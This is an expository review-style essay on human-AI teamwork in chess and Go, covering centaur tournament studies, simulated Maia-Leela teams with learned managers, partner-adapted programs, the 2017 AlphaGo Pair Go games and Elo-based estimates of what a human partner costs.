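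The evidence that the two skills are unrelated is weaker than it seems. It comes from a model that tests only whether a player's centaur results changed as that player's own rating changed. Many adults' ratings move little over a few years, so the model provides little evidence about whether a player rated 2400 makes a better centaur than one rated 1800. The possible negative relationship (p = 0.06) appeared only in program tournaments and rests on 84 games.

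All the results for program tournaments are fragile because 77% of the 122 games were drawn, so only about 28 had a winner. The model also estimated the effects of many other factors from those same games.

Past results are also an awkward measure of skill. They may predict future results because the more successful entrants had faster computers or better opening books, and the researchers don't list either among their controls. They partly addressed this problem by counting how many different programs a person had used, which doesn't depend on results. People who had used more programs lost fewer centaur games. The number of centaur games a person had played made no difference, so the benefit didn't come simply from tournament practice.

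The choice of players also matters, because restricting the sample to FIDE members probably left out people such as Anson Williams, who won freestyle tournaments without a chess rating. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of them had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official rating, averaging 1994. The researchers call that average modest, but it is nearly 200 points above the average in their own sample.

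Strong players also left centaur chess over time. The average rating of centaurs in the sample fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their chess skill had lost its value. They found similar results when they looked only at 2005 to 2008. But prize money also became scarce after 2008, which would have driven professionals away in any case.

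Finally, the study compares centaurs with one another, so it is relevant only to the second half of Kasparov's claim. It can show that some people work with programs better than others, but not that any of them improve on how the program would play alone.

### Irrelevant, or needed up to a point?

Krakowski and colleagues write that centaurs "must not rely on their chess playing capabilities", because the machine's are better. That is good advice for choosing between two moves in a position the program evaluates well, but someone who knew no chess might not be able to recognise the positions it misjudges.

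Dagh Nielsen exploited Rybka's weakness in pawn endgames in the fifth freestyle qualifier, which required knowing both the program and chess. A computer engineer could have learned of the weakness from test games, but would have found it harder to see when such an endgame might arise.

Both views can be partly right. A rating measures how well someone plays unaided, which depends heavily on calculation and memory. A program supplies both, so ratings could stop predicting results even if some of the skills they measure are still useful. A centaur may also need a certain amount of chess knowledge but gain little from more. FIDE members with an average rating of 1800 would mostly have more than that amount, so a sample of them can't show how players with less would do.

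The threshold, if there is one, may move as programs improve. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between decisions that a person and a program make better together and decisions that the stronger of them makes just as well alone. Judging which partner to trust may not require a person, since the simulated teams of Maia and Leela include a trained manager that chooses between the players.

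### Advice that players can't fully check

*Deception Chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that tested whether people could use advice from AI systems when they couldn't verify it. A weak player chose the moves against a computer opponent, while three stronger human players suggested moves and argued about them. Only one adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. Nobody was allowed computer help.

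In the first game, the player's strength was very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, and the strongest advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. The player won, although he was wrong about whom to trust, giving a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Three decisions show how this happened:

- On move 17 he took bad advice from a liar and advanced a pawn to d6, his first serious mistake.
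- On move 21 the honest adviser recommended putting the queen on d5. A liar objected that it might get trapped there, an argument he had made up to win trust, and the player chose a safer square. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real.
- On move 30 the honest adviser suggested a pawn advance that would have led to a simple winning endgame. It involved a sacrifice, so everyone was suspicious, and the player refused. He won anyway.

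The player concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He felt he was playing better than usual and found it much easier to judge a suggestion than to think of a good move himself.

But his test was easy, because his opponent played at an estimated rating of 1200 to 1300 and gave away pawns for nothing. One liar had planned to earn the player's trust by being honest and betray him later, but the game ended before the liar could do much damage.

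In the second game, the player was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, a dishonest adviser encouraged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short. The player took the rook, lost his queen on the next move and was soon checkmated. Chess notation had also confused him, so deception was not the only cause of the loss. Still, the loss fits the idea of a threshold, since he knew too little to tell which adviser's explanation made sense.

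Two games are too few to show how often people refuse good advice or accept bad advice, but larger experiments outside chess give some figures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 32% of their overrides were right. At that rate, overriding does more harm than good unless a good override gains more than twice as much as a bad one loses. More detailed displays changed how often participants accepted correct advice but did not noticeably help them catch the AI's mistakes.

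Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did better. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI's help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right answer. As with the centaurs, skill at the task did not predict skill at using AI. Some strong teams refused too much good advice and some weak teams accepted too much bad advice, while teams of middling skill balanced these two risks best.

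In the quiz experiment, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. A chess player who consults several programs could make the same mistake by trusting whichever one recommends the move they already like. Comparing programs is useful only if the player is willing to change their choice.

Experts may be harder to advise because they trust advice less. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) examined how expertise affects people's trust in an AI that explains itself, and how that trust affects their behaviour. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a correct answer without an explanation, the tutors still got 20.6% of the decisions wrong, compared with 13.4% for the public. With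 a written explanation alone, the groups did not differ significantly.

If the same is true in chess, grandmasters are at a disadvantage as centaurs, because their programs don't give explanations in words. However, tutors and quiz teams work with AI that is often wrong. Modern chess programs are wrong much less often, so habitually rejecting their advice should do more harm.

### Teaching people what AlphaZero knows

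A person who understood a program's ideas might refuse fewer of its good moves. Millions of players already study their games with programs, but they seem to learn less from this than one might expect. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people for more than five years on the chess site Lichess, where players can ask a program to point out the mistakes in a finished game. On average, this feedback had no effect on improvement once the researchers accounted for motivation. Players who used it improved more than those who didn't, but they were also more motivated. Stronger players used the feedback more often and benefited more, so it widened the gap in skill.

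That feedback shows a player the best move in each position, but the player still has to work out the general idea behind it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside AlphaZero and teach them to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier, all of whom had held world championship titles.

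AlphaZero's network converts a position into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in these numbers, represented by a vector v. They compared the line that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that its search had rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for a vector that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

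The concept is then at least as strongly present throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the reverse holds. Among the vectors that met these conditions, the method favoured those with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

Most of the vectors were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, partly trained version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in grandmasters' games could account for them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

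Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts, with about four puzzles for each. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
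|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

With so few puzzles, the margin of error on the overall gain of 22 points is about 18 points either way. Much of the gain also comes from the first grandmaster. The others went from 33% to 49%, a difference that could easily be luck. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange-looking moves. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to test this. The researchers did make that comparison with the partly trained versions of AlphaZero, which improved much less from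 studying random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this would be of limited help to a human-AI team. Schut and colleagues distinguish what only machines know from what only people know, and their method teaches people the first kind of knowledge. A player who had learned why AlphaZero provokes a pawn to h6 would be less likely to refuse the queen sacrifice that depends on it, but the lesson would not help that player find the positions that AlphaZero misjudges.

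## Simulated teams of a human-like and a superhuman chess program

A test of synergy compares a team's score with the score each member gets alone, but freestyle tournaments seldom showed the members' separate scores. Researchers can measure all three by replacing the person with a program that plays like a human. The team and each member alone can then play a thousand games from the same openings against the same opponent.

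Two studies paired Maia, a chess program that imitates people, with another program. In one, a third program chose between their moves. In the other, Maia and a much stronger program shared the moves, and neither could overrule the other.

### How well Maia imitates people

Maia's neural network has the same general design as Leela's, but it learned from games between people instead of games against itself. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the chess site Lichess. Each version learned from 12 million games. Given a position and the last six moves by each side, it outputs the move that a person at that level is most likely to play. It does not search ahead. Adding a small tree search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because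 the search found good moves that people overlook.

Five of the Maia versions predicted between 50.8 and 52.9% of people's moves at the skill level where each did best. The best Leela network predicted 46.0% and the best version of Stockfish 41.1%. A chess position has more than 30 legal moves on average, so predicting half of people's moves takes considerable knowledge of how they play. Each Maia version was most accurate for players close to its own level. Weakened versions of Stockfish were all most accurate for the strongest players in the test, so limiting a program's search makes it weaker without making it play like a weaker person. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, which matters because a program standing in for a human partner has to reproduce them.

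Later versions of Maia predict human moves more accurately. Maia-2 is a single network that covers all skill levels, sorted into 11 rating groups from below 1100 to 2000 and above (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on the same fast Lichess games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0% and the new Maia-3 57.1%. The original therefore misses some predictable features of human play, and both team studies used it.

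Unlike a real partner, Maia always plays the most likely move. People sometimes play unlikely moves, which are often worse, and this may be why Maia plays better than the people it learned from. *ChessArena* (2025) reports a rating of about 1600 on real chess platforms for the version trained on players rated 1100. Maia also represents a whole population of players instead of one person. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one person's games makes Maia 4 or 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting that person's moves, but requires at least 5,000 of their games. A newer method needs only about 20.

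Time pressure is largely missing too. Maia's training data left out the fastest games and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, and Maia-3 has a similar gap. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model that takes clock times into account predicted moves more accurately than Maia-3, by 1.3 percentage points overall and 4.9 in the worst time trouble. A team that includes Maia therefore avoids the hurried decisions and mouse slips that make real centaurs lose points.

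The most important difference is that Maia imitates people playing without help. It can't prepare an opening for a particular opponent or explore a line with a program before choosing a move. Simulated teams therefore test only whether the moves people would play unaided can improve a program's play.

### A manager chooses between two moves

Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein paired the 1900 version of Maia with Leela. Neither program searched ahead, so each proposed the move its network ranked highest. If both proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" picked one of the two. In a real centaur, the person both proposes moves and decides whose move to play. The simulation gave these jobs to different programs, so the researchers could change how the team decided without changing the proposed moves.

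The researchers started with a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia. The opponent was Stockfish 11, restricted to its shallowest search setting. Each team, and each player alone, played 1,000 games, starting from each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black. The table shows the average score per game.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −0.048 |
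| Maia alone | 0.3995 | |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 | +0.078 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 | +0.102 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5435 | +0.144 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 | +0.400 |

Every team in the table outscored both of its members, so all the managers achieved synergy. By the Elo formula, the team with the trained manager was about 100 points stronger than Maia alone, and the team with the oracle was about 310 points stronger. Chance typically shifts a score over 1,000 games by about 0.015, so the gains over Maia are too large to attribute to chance.

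The researchers also tried choosing between the two proposals at random. This team scored between Leela and Maia, so having two different players was no advantage unless something selected the right one at the right time. The team did not score below its weaker member, as it might have if the random switching had kept interrupting the players' plans. But these players don't search, so they judge each position afresh and have few plans to interrupt. A partner who had calculated a ten-move attack would lose more from an interruption.

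### Why a much stronger expert hardly helped

The expert manager, Stockfish 14, evaluated the positions after Maia's move and after Leela's, then picked the move with the better evaluation. The researchers tested it at search depths of 1, 3, 5 and 15. At depth 15, Stockfish playing its own moves would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent, but the team it managed never scored above 0.501.

Having to choose between two moves that may both be bad can't be the main reason for the low ceiling, because the oracle also had to choose between Maia's and Leela's moves and scored 0.799. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert suffers from the "curse of knowledge", in which someone who knows a subject well overestimates what others will manage. Stockfish evaluates a move as if equally good moves will follow, but Maia and Leela have to play the rest of the game.

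Suppose one player proposes a sacrifice and the other a quiet move. With expert play afterwards, the sacrifice has an expected score of 0.90 and the quiet move 0.70, so an expert choosing between them picks the sacrifice. But the sacrifice works only if the team finds a difficult follow-up, which it does one time in three. Otherwise, the expected score drops to 0.15. For this team, the sacrifice is worth ⅓ × 0.90 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.40. If the quiet move is worth 0.60 with the same players, the expert has chosen the wrong move because it assumed expert play afterwards. A deeper search would make it more confident in the sacrifice.

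This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would give the expert an accurate model of how Maia and Leela continue the game, and change nothing else.

### Learning which player to trust

The second practical manager began with no knowledge of chess. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and seeing the results. Each round of training had four steps:

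1. The current manager ran a set of games, and the researchers recorded every position where Maia and Leela disagreed.
2. From each of these positions they played the game out twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's. The current manager settled any later disagreements.
3. The two results gave an estimate of which move had been better for this team against this opponent.
4. A neural network trained on these estimates and became the manager for the next round.

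The estimates in step 3 already include the mistakes that Maia and Leela later make, so this manager avoids the expert's error. Its team scored 0.5435, against 0.501 for the best expert. That lead is two or three times the statistical error, so it is less certain than either manager's gain over Maia alone.

The network received only the position, not the two proposed moves. It could learn that Maia tends to do better in a certain kind of position, but it couldn't compare the moves. To check whether it had learned to predict them anyway, the researchers measured its attention, the weight that this type of network gives to each square. The squares involved in Maia's and Leela's moves got no more attention than those in Stockfish's moves or in random legal ones. Pieces got more attention than empty squares, and pieces under attack got more than safe ones, although no one had programmed the network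 with the rules for how pieces move.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of the game but doesn't need to know more than the players. They think a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a centaur. This fits the idea that real centaurs need chess skill only up to a point, but the network's attention is indirect evidence. It shows which squares the network weighted heavily, but doesn't show whether the network would have chosen worse without information about those squares.

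The network's preferences were also hard to describe. The researchers compared the positions it assigned to Maia with those it assigned to Leela on 15 features familiar to players, such as pawn structure, king safety and the number of available moves. The differences were all small, with none above 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The old division of labour, in which the program handled tactics and the person handled strategy, no longer explained who should move.

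When the network chose Maia, the team had on average 28.2 points of material to the opponent's 22.7, a lead of more than a rook. When it chose Leela, the team's average lead was only 1.0 point. Leela without search may be poor at finishing off games it is already winning. But the two groups of positions overlapped heavily, so letting Maia play whenever the team is ahead would be a crude rule.

### What the oracle knew

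In this study, an oracle is a manager with information that no real manager could have during a game. A perfect oracle would follow every possible sequence of choices between Maia and Leela to the end of the game. That would take far too much computing, so the researchers used an approximation. Whenever Maia and Leela proposed different moves, the approximate oracle simulated the rest of the game once after each move. In these simulations, the better of the two players made all the team's later moves against an exact copy of the opponent. The oracle then chose the move that had led to the better result.

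Its score of 0.799, twice Maia's, is a lower bound on what a perfect oracle could achieve with the same two players. Shoresh and Loewenstein take it as evidence of great potential for synergy between people and programs. The score shows at least that the two players' proposals often included a winning sequence of moves.

The oracle had access to its own players' future moves, which a centaur can partly learn to predict from experience. It also had access to every reply the opponent would make, which no centaur has. It could therefore choose an unsound move because this particular opponent would answer it badly, and a Stockfish with almost no search makes many such errors. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from access to the opponent's replies.

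It is also unclear how much it matters that one player is human-like. Any two players who often disagree give an oracle many possible games to choose from, and some of those games will end in wins. Running the same oracle on two different Leela networks of equal strength would show how much Maia's human style adds.

### When Leela is the stronger player

The near-equal team's results are weak evidence about today's centaurs, because its Leela was weaker than a program that imitates good amateurs. So the researchers repeated the experiment with three successively stronger Leela networks and the same Maia. They also strengthened the opponent each time, setting Stockfish 14's search depth to 4, 7 and then 10, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. The team now had to beat Leela's score to show synergy.

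With the first of these stronger networks, both practical managers still achieved synergy, but this time the expert did better than the trained manager. The expert's assumption that strong play would follow may have been less wrong once Leela could play more of the good follow-up moves. With the two strongest networks, neither practical manager improved on Leela alone, though the oracle still did by a considerable margin.

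Shoresh and Loewenstein's explanation is that the weaker player has only a few valuable moves to offer, and they are hard to find. The oracle chose the weaker player much less often than the other managers did, yet its teams scored far more. It chose the weaker player less often partly because its simulations always continued with the stronger player. Even so, its results suggest that a few of Maia's moves mattered a great deal.

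Suppose Maia's move is better in 2 of every 100 disagreements. A manager that identifies the better move 90% of the time, whichever player proposed it, will on average choose Maia's move correctly 1.8 times and wrongly 9.8 times. Only about 16% of its decisions to follow Maia are right, and by the override formula the team probably loses points. A manager that always followed Leela would be right 98 times out of 100 without evaluating any moves. This imbalance also makes the network hard to train, because Leela's move is the correct choice in nearly all the examples.

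The gap between the players in these experiments was also smaller than the one most people face. Leela played without search even in the most unequal team, whereas a person using it at home would normally let it search. If both practical managers failed against this weaker form, a person choosing between their own moves and the full program's has a harder task.

No people took part, but the researchers checked whether Maia still played like a human when Leela's moves led it into unfamiliar positions. In 10,000 disagreements, Maia was more likely than Leela to capture, give check or castle, and less likely to move along the edge of the board. Chess writers have described all of these as human tendencies. Maia didn't show another human tendency, avoiding backward moves. The check compared Maia only with Leela, so it doesn't show how often a person would have chosen Maia's move in those positions.

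Unlike these managers, real centaurs could also reject both proposals, ask the program to look further into one, or choose an opening that suited the team. In the simulation, picking between two finished suggestions was not enough when one partner was much stronger.

### A strong program built for a weak partner

In the Maia-Leela teams, both players chose moves as if they were playing alone. Hamade and colleagues instead adapted the strong player to the weak one. They used two team games, the coin-toss game described earlier and hand-and-brain chess, where the strong program named the piece and the weak one moved it.

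An ordinary chess program is badly suited to either game because, like the expert manager, it chooses its moves as if strong moves will follow. In the earlier example, the sacrifice needed a follow-up that the weak player would find one time in three. If a coin toss decides who moves next, and the strong program always finds the follow-up, the team's chance of playing it is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. If the sacrifice needs three such moves in a row, the chance falls to (⅔)³, or about 30%. A program that takes its partner into account would usually play the quiet move.

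Hamade and colleagues developed three ways to make a program do this, all starting from Leela or its methods:

- The first changes the tree search. Where the weak partner might be the one to move, the search uses Maia's predictions of what it would play instead of assuming a strong move.
- The second looks only a short way ahead. It uses models of the other players to estimate how likely each continuation is, then picks the move with the best average outcome.
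- The third learns from experience. The network trains on games in the team format, so the results it learns from already include the weak partner's mistakes.

The first two need a model of the partner during play. The third adapts to its partners mostly during training, but what it learns is specific to the partners it trained with.

The programs adapted in these ways outperformed Leela as team players in both games. In the coin-toss game with a weak Maia on each side, the best score was the 66.5% mentioned earlier, equivalent to a lead of about 119 Elo points. But in ordinary chess, none of the adapted programs scored more than 14% against Leela, which made them at least 315 Elo points weaker.

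In the coin-toss game, the most successful adapted program and its partner together lost an average of 2.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with about 2.69 for Leela and its partner. Over a 50-move game, this difference of roughly 0.32 points per move adds up to about 16 points, almost exactly the adapted team's margin above 50%.

The adapted program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, so the benefit came from the weak players' moves. The adapted program could help its own partner, and it could also steer the game into positions where Leela's partner was likely to blunder. The averages combine these two effects. A centaur playing against an unattended program would benefit only from the help, because its opponent would have no weak partner.

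The same figures allow a rough estimate of when such adaptation helps. The adapted program gave away 0.21 points more per move than Leela did, while its partner gave away 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner. If those differences stayed the same however often the partner moved, the adaptation would help only when the partner made more than one move in five. The true threshold is probably higher, since some of the 0.84 came from making the opposing partner play worse. Someone who overrides a program five times in a 50-move game makes one move in ten, so a program that plays the best moves is likely to be the better partner for them.

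The adaptation reduces the harm done by a weak partner who has to make some of the moves, but it doesn't produce synergy. Even the adapted team gave away about twice as much per move as Leela did on its own moves, so Leela playing alone would surely have done better.

### Putting people back into the team

Later studies have paired AI with real people, but none repeats the Maia-Leela experiment with a person in Maia's place. The closest to Hamade and colleagues' idea is *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), which describes an AI partner that adjusts to the other player's skill and style in a cooperative cooking game. With human partners, it earned 22 to 47% more reward than an earlier method. Because this result compares two AI partners, it shows that adapting to people can help a team whose members must share the work, but not whether the team did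 better than the AI could have done without a person.

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 club members play hand-and-brain chess with Maia as their partner. Before every move, the player chose either to name the piece for Maia to move or to move a piece that Maia named. Maia played at a fixed level of 1500, while the players' Chess.com ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Each opponent was a program rated close to the player's level.

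The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a score of 71%. A person playing alone against an equally rated opponent should score about 50%, so working with Maia may have helped. But the players always had White, and a Chess.com program's rating may not match a person's. Maia was also much stronger than a person rated 400 and much weaker than one rated 2200. Since neither the people nor Maia played the same opponents alone, the score can't establish synergy.

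The study provides some evidence that teams play worse just after switching decision-makers. Players changed roles on 405 of their 1,167 moves. On the turns the researchers analysed for move quality, the team gave away an average of 0.79 pawns after a change of role and 0.60 when the roles stayed the same. After allowing for differences between players, the expected loss was about 29% higher after a switch. The switch could have broken up a plan, or the player could have switched because they were already confused. Players' eyes moved around the board less predictably before a switch, which fits the second explanation. The positions were not measurably more critical before a switch.

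Nobody told the players how strong Maia was, so they also had to work that out. Several assumed at first that it was at least as good as they were. Some changed their minds after a few strange moves, and one became convinced that Maia was making bad moves on purpose. On average, players rated their trust in it at 3 out of 6.

Some players then adapted their choices to Maia, as Hamade and colleagues had built their programs to do with a weaker partner. One named the piece to limit the moves Maia "could screw up in". Another spent most of the middlegame choosing pieces that Maia was unlikely to lose. These players thought Maia was weak, although it was probably stronger than the lower-rated players.

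## AlphaGo and professional Go players on the same side

Gu Li and Lian Xiao, two leading Chinese professionals, knew how strong their program was, unlike several of the club players who partnered Maia. According to the game archive *AlphaGo*, each had lost three fast online games to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo around New Year 2017, in a run of 60 games that the program won without a loss. In May 2017, at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, each played a game with a copy of AlphaGo as his partner. Later that day, five other professionals played as a team against AlphaGo.

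### Territory, points and partners

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Each side tries to enclose more of the board than the other and scores points for the area it encloses, called territory. Black moves first, so White gets a few extra points, called komi, as compensation. A win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty, and a player who is clearly losing normally resigns.

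Pair Go partners alternate moves without consulting each other. They therefore have to work out what their partner's moves mean as well as analyse their opponents' moves, as the American Go Association's *Pair Go* explains.

This is hard with a program as a partner. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes how strong players judge the whole board, make a plan and choose moves that further it, while trying to infer the other player's plan. Programs don't plan this way, and their moves often seem to a person to abandon what they were doing before.

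### Gu Li and Lian Xiao's game

Gu Li and one copy of AlphaGo played Black, and Lian Xiao and another copy played White. Each side had an hour, then a minute per move. They moved in a fixed order: Gu, Lian, Black's AlphaGo, White's AlphaGo. White won by resignation after 220 moves, so each of the four made 55.

The order of play may have favoured Black slightly. When Lian made a mistake, Gu's AlphaGo moved next and could punish it at once. When Gu made one, Lian had to find the punishment, and if he missed it, Gu's AlphaGo could repair the damage.

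CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) describes how two professionals, Gu and Lian, were puzzled when both copies of AlphaGo began to play moves that went against Go tradition after about 30 stones. Both players started to think for much longer. Lian used up his hour and had to play each remaining move within a minute. He then found a weakness in Black's position on the left side and turned the game by threatening to capture a large group of stones.

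The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, describes smoother cooperation, in which the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. Both accounts could be right if the professionals accepted moves they didn't understand, which is reasonable with a partner that had beaten them every time.

AlphaGo could partly cope with a partner's unexpected move because it searched again from whatever position was on the board. But according to Okun's report from the summit in Wuzhen, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said the new version had learned from games its predecessors played against themselves. Its evaluation of a position would therefore have reflected how well AlphaGo could play it, although Gu or Lian was going to make half of the team's remaining moves. There is no sign that DeepMind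 adapted the program to a weaker partner, as Hamade and colleagues later did with Leela.

### Gu Li refuses to resign

After move 198, when it was AlphaGo's turn to play for Black, it proposed resigning. Gu refused, and agreed only when AlphaGo proposed it again some moves later.

This was the only time at Wuzhen that a person vetoed a program's decision. The veto could not lose points, because resigning would have scored zero and playing on could not score less. In the override formula, the loss from a bad override, l, is zero, so Gu did not need any chance of being right to break even.

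Gu's chances may also have been slightly better than AlphaGo calculated, because Lian had to make half of White's remaining moves at a minute each and was more likely to blunder than AlphaGo. But Gu was just as capable of making a mistake for Black, and White kept its lead.

### Five professionals against AlphaGo

In the afternoon Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing played Black against AlphaGo. All five had been world champions. They could talk throughout the game and try out variations on a separate board. Each side had two and a half hours, followed by three one-minute periods. AlphaGo won by resignation after 254 moves.

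The five had no program to help them, so the game tested whether pooling human knowledge could make up for the gap in strength. One loss can't show how much the consultation helped. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* suggests that playing five against one put more pressure on the professionals, and Chen said the format took a lot of coordination.

Near the end, the five tried a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo gave up much more, because it was so far ahead that the points made no difference. The program was known for such "slack" moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain that it chose moves by the probability of winning, so once a win was secure, it did not favor efficient ones.

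That habit is harmless when the program plays alone, but it could lose the game when the program plays with a partner. Suppose AlphaGo is 15 points ahead and gives up 10 of them because it can still win comfortably. If its partner then makes a six-point mistake, the team is behind. A program that allowed for its partner's mistakes would try to keep the larger lead.

### The missing opponent

AlphaGo played on both sides of the pair game, so one copy was bound to lose. The International Go Federation wrote that human players had "finally had a taste of 'beating AlphaGo'", but the result doesn't show whether a professional makes AlphaGo stronger or weaker. At most, it is weak evidence that Lian was a better partner than Gu that morning.

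A proper test would have been easy to arrange, with a human-AlphaGo pair playing against AlphaGo by itself. AlphaGo would average 0.5 against an identical copy if each took Black equally often, and Gu and Lian had each lost all three of their games against it. The pair would therefore show synergy if it scored clearly above 0.5. Ten straight losses would be strong evidence that the person weakened the program, since an equally strong pair would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten.

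Google DeepMind (2017) presented the Pair Go game as a way of "learning together" when it announced the summit, and Silver said that the day wasn't really about winning or losing. Among the players, Gu expected the surprising moves to give people new ideas, and Lian said that AlphaGo could bring more imagination to the game, though he didn't think it was invincible.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the summit. No later event in China, Japan or Korea up to 2026 seems to have supplied the missing comparison between a human-AI pair and the same program playing alone. Professionals may have played other pair games with programs since then, but nobody appears to have published results for both.

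The closest thing to a measurement of how well a professional and a Go program play as a team comes from a case of cheating. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament game against one of the top players. She confessed two months later. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) compared her first 50 moves in that game with her first 50 in each of 51 other games. They used the open-source program Leela Zero to estimate how much each move reduced her probability of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

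Her average loss was 1.02 percentage points per move in the game where she cheated and 2.35 in the others. The median fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.60, so the program seems to have helped mainly by preventing large mistakes. This is augmentation, but the measure could not have detected synergy, because it counts Leela Zero's choice as a loss of zero and hardly any move can score better.

### What one human move in two would cost

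The same study includes 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made in official games between January 2014 and March 2020. The average game lasted 216 moves, 108 per side. The average move lowered the player's probability of winning by 3.49 percentage points. Half of the moves lowered it by less than 1.68 points and a quarter by less than 0.39, so a minority of larger mistakes accounts for much of the average.

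In a pair, the professional would make 54 of the team's 108 moves. At 3.49 percentage points each, those moves would lose 188 points, but the team has only about 50 to lose at the start. In a game between two people, a player's losses can total more than 100 points because the opponent's mistakes restore some of what the player has lost. An opposing AlphaGo playing alone would give back very little. The professional's AlphaGo partner couldn't recover the points by playing well either, since even the best move only preserves the position's value. At the average rate, the professional would use up the team's 50 points after about 14 moves, or around move 57 of the game.

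The straight sum exaggerates the loss, because a mistake lowers the chance of winning by fewer percentage points when the team is already losing. One way to allow for this is to work with odds. A drop from 50% to 46.51% multiplies the odds of winning by 0.465/0.535, or about 0.87. If each of the 54 human moves had this effect, the odds against the team would be about 1,900 to 1, equivalent to a deficit of about 1,300 Elo points.

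This figure is also too high. The same calculation for a professional who makes all 108 moves gives a deficit of about 2,600 points, but the real gap is smaller. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates programs' strength on the rating scale used for professionals. It puts the final version of ELF OpenGo, a superhuman open-source program, at 4395 or more, and KataGo without search, which plays at the level of a weak professional, at about 2738, so the gap is about 1,650 points. The calculation may overshoot because Leela Zero both picks the best move and scores it, so errors in its evaluations tend to inflate the score of the move it picks.

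It is safer to start from the gap in strength between the program and the person. Adding Elo points multiplies the odds of winning, so if every human move reduces the odds by the same factor, a person who makes half of the team's moves lowers its rating by half of the gap. AlphaGo's 60 straight wins suggest a minimum for that gap. An opponent rated about 500 points lower would have one chance in 20 of winning each game, and would lose 60 in a row only about 5% of the time. The program's lead over the professionals it met online was therefore probably more than 500 points, at least in fast games.

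| Program's lead over its human partner | Pair's deficit against the program alone | Pair's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 1,650 | 825 | 0.01 |

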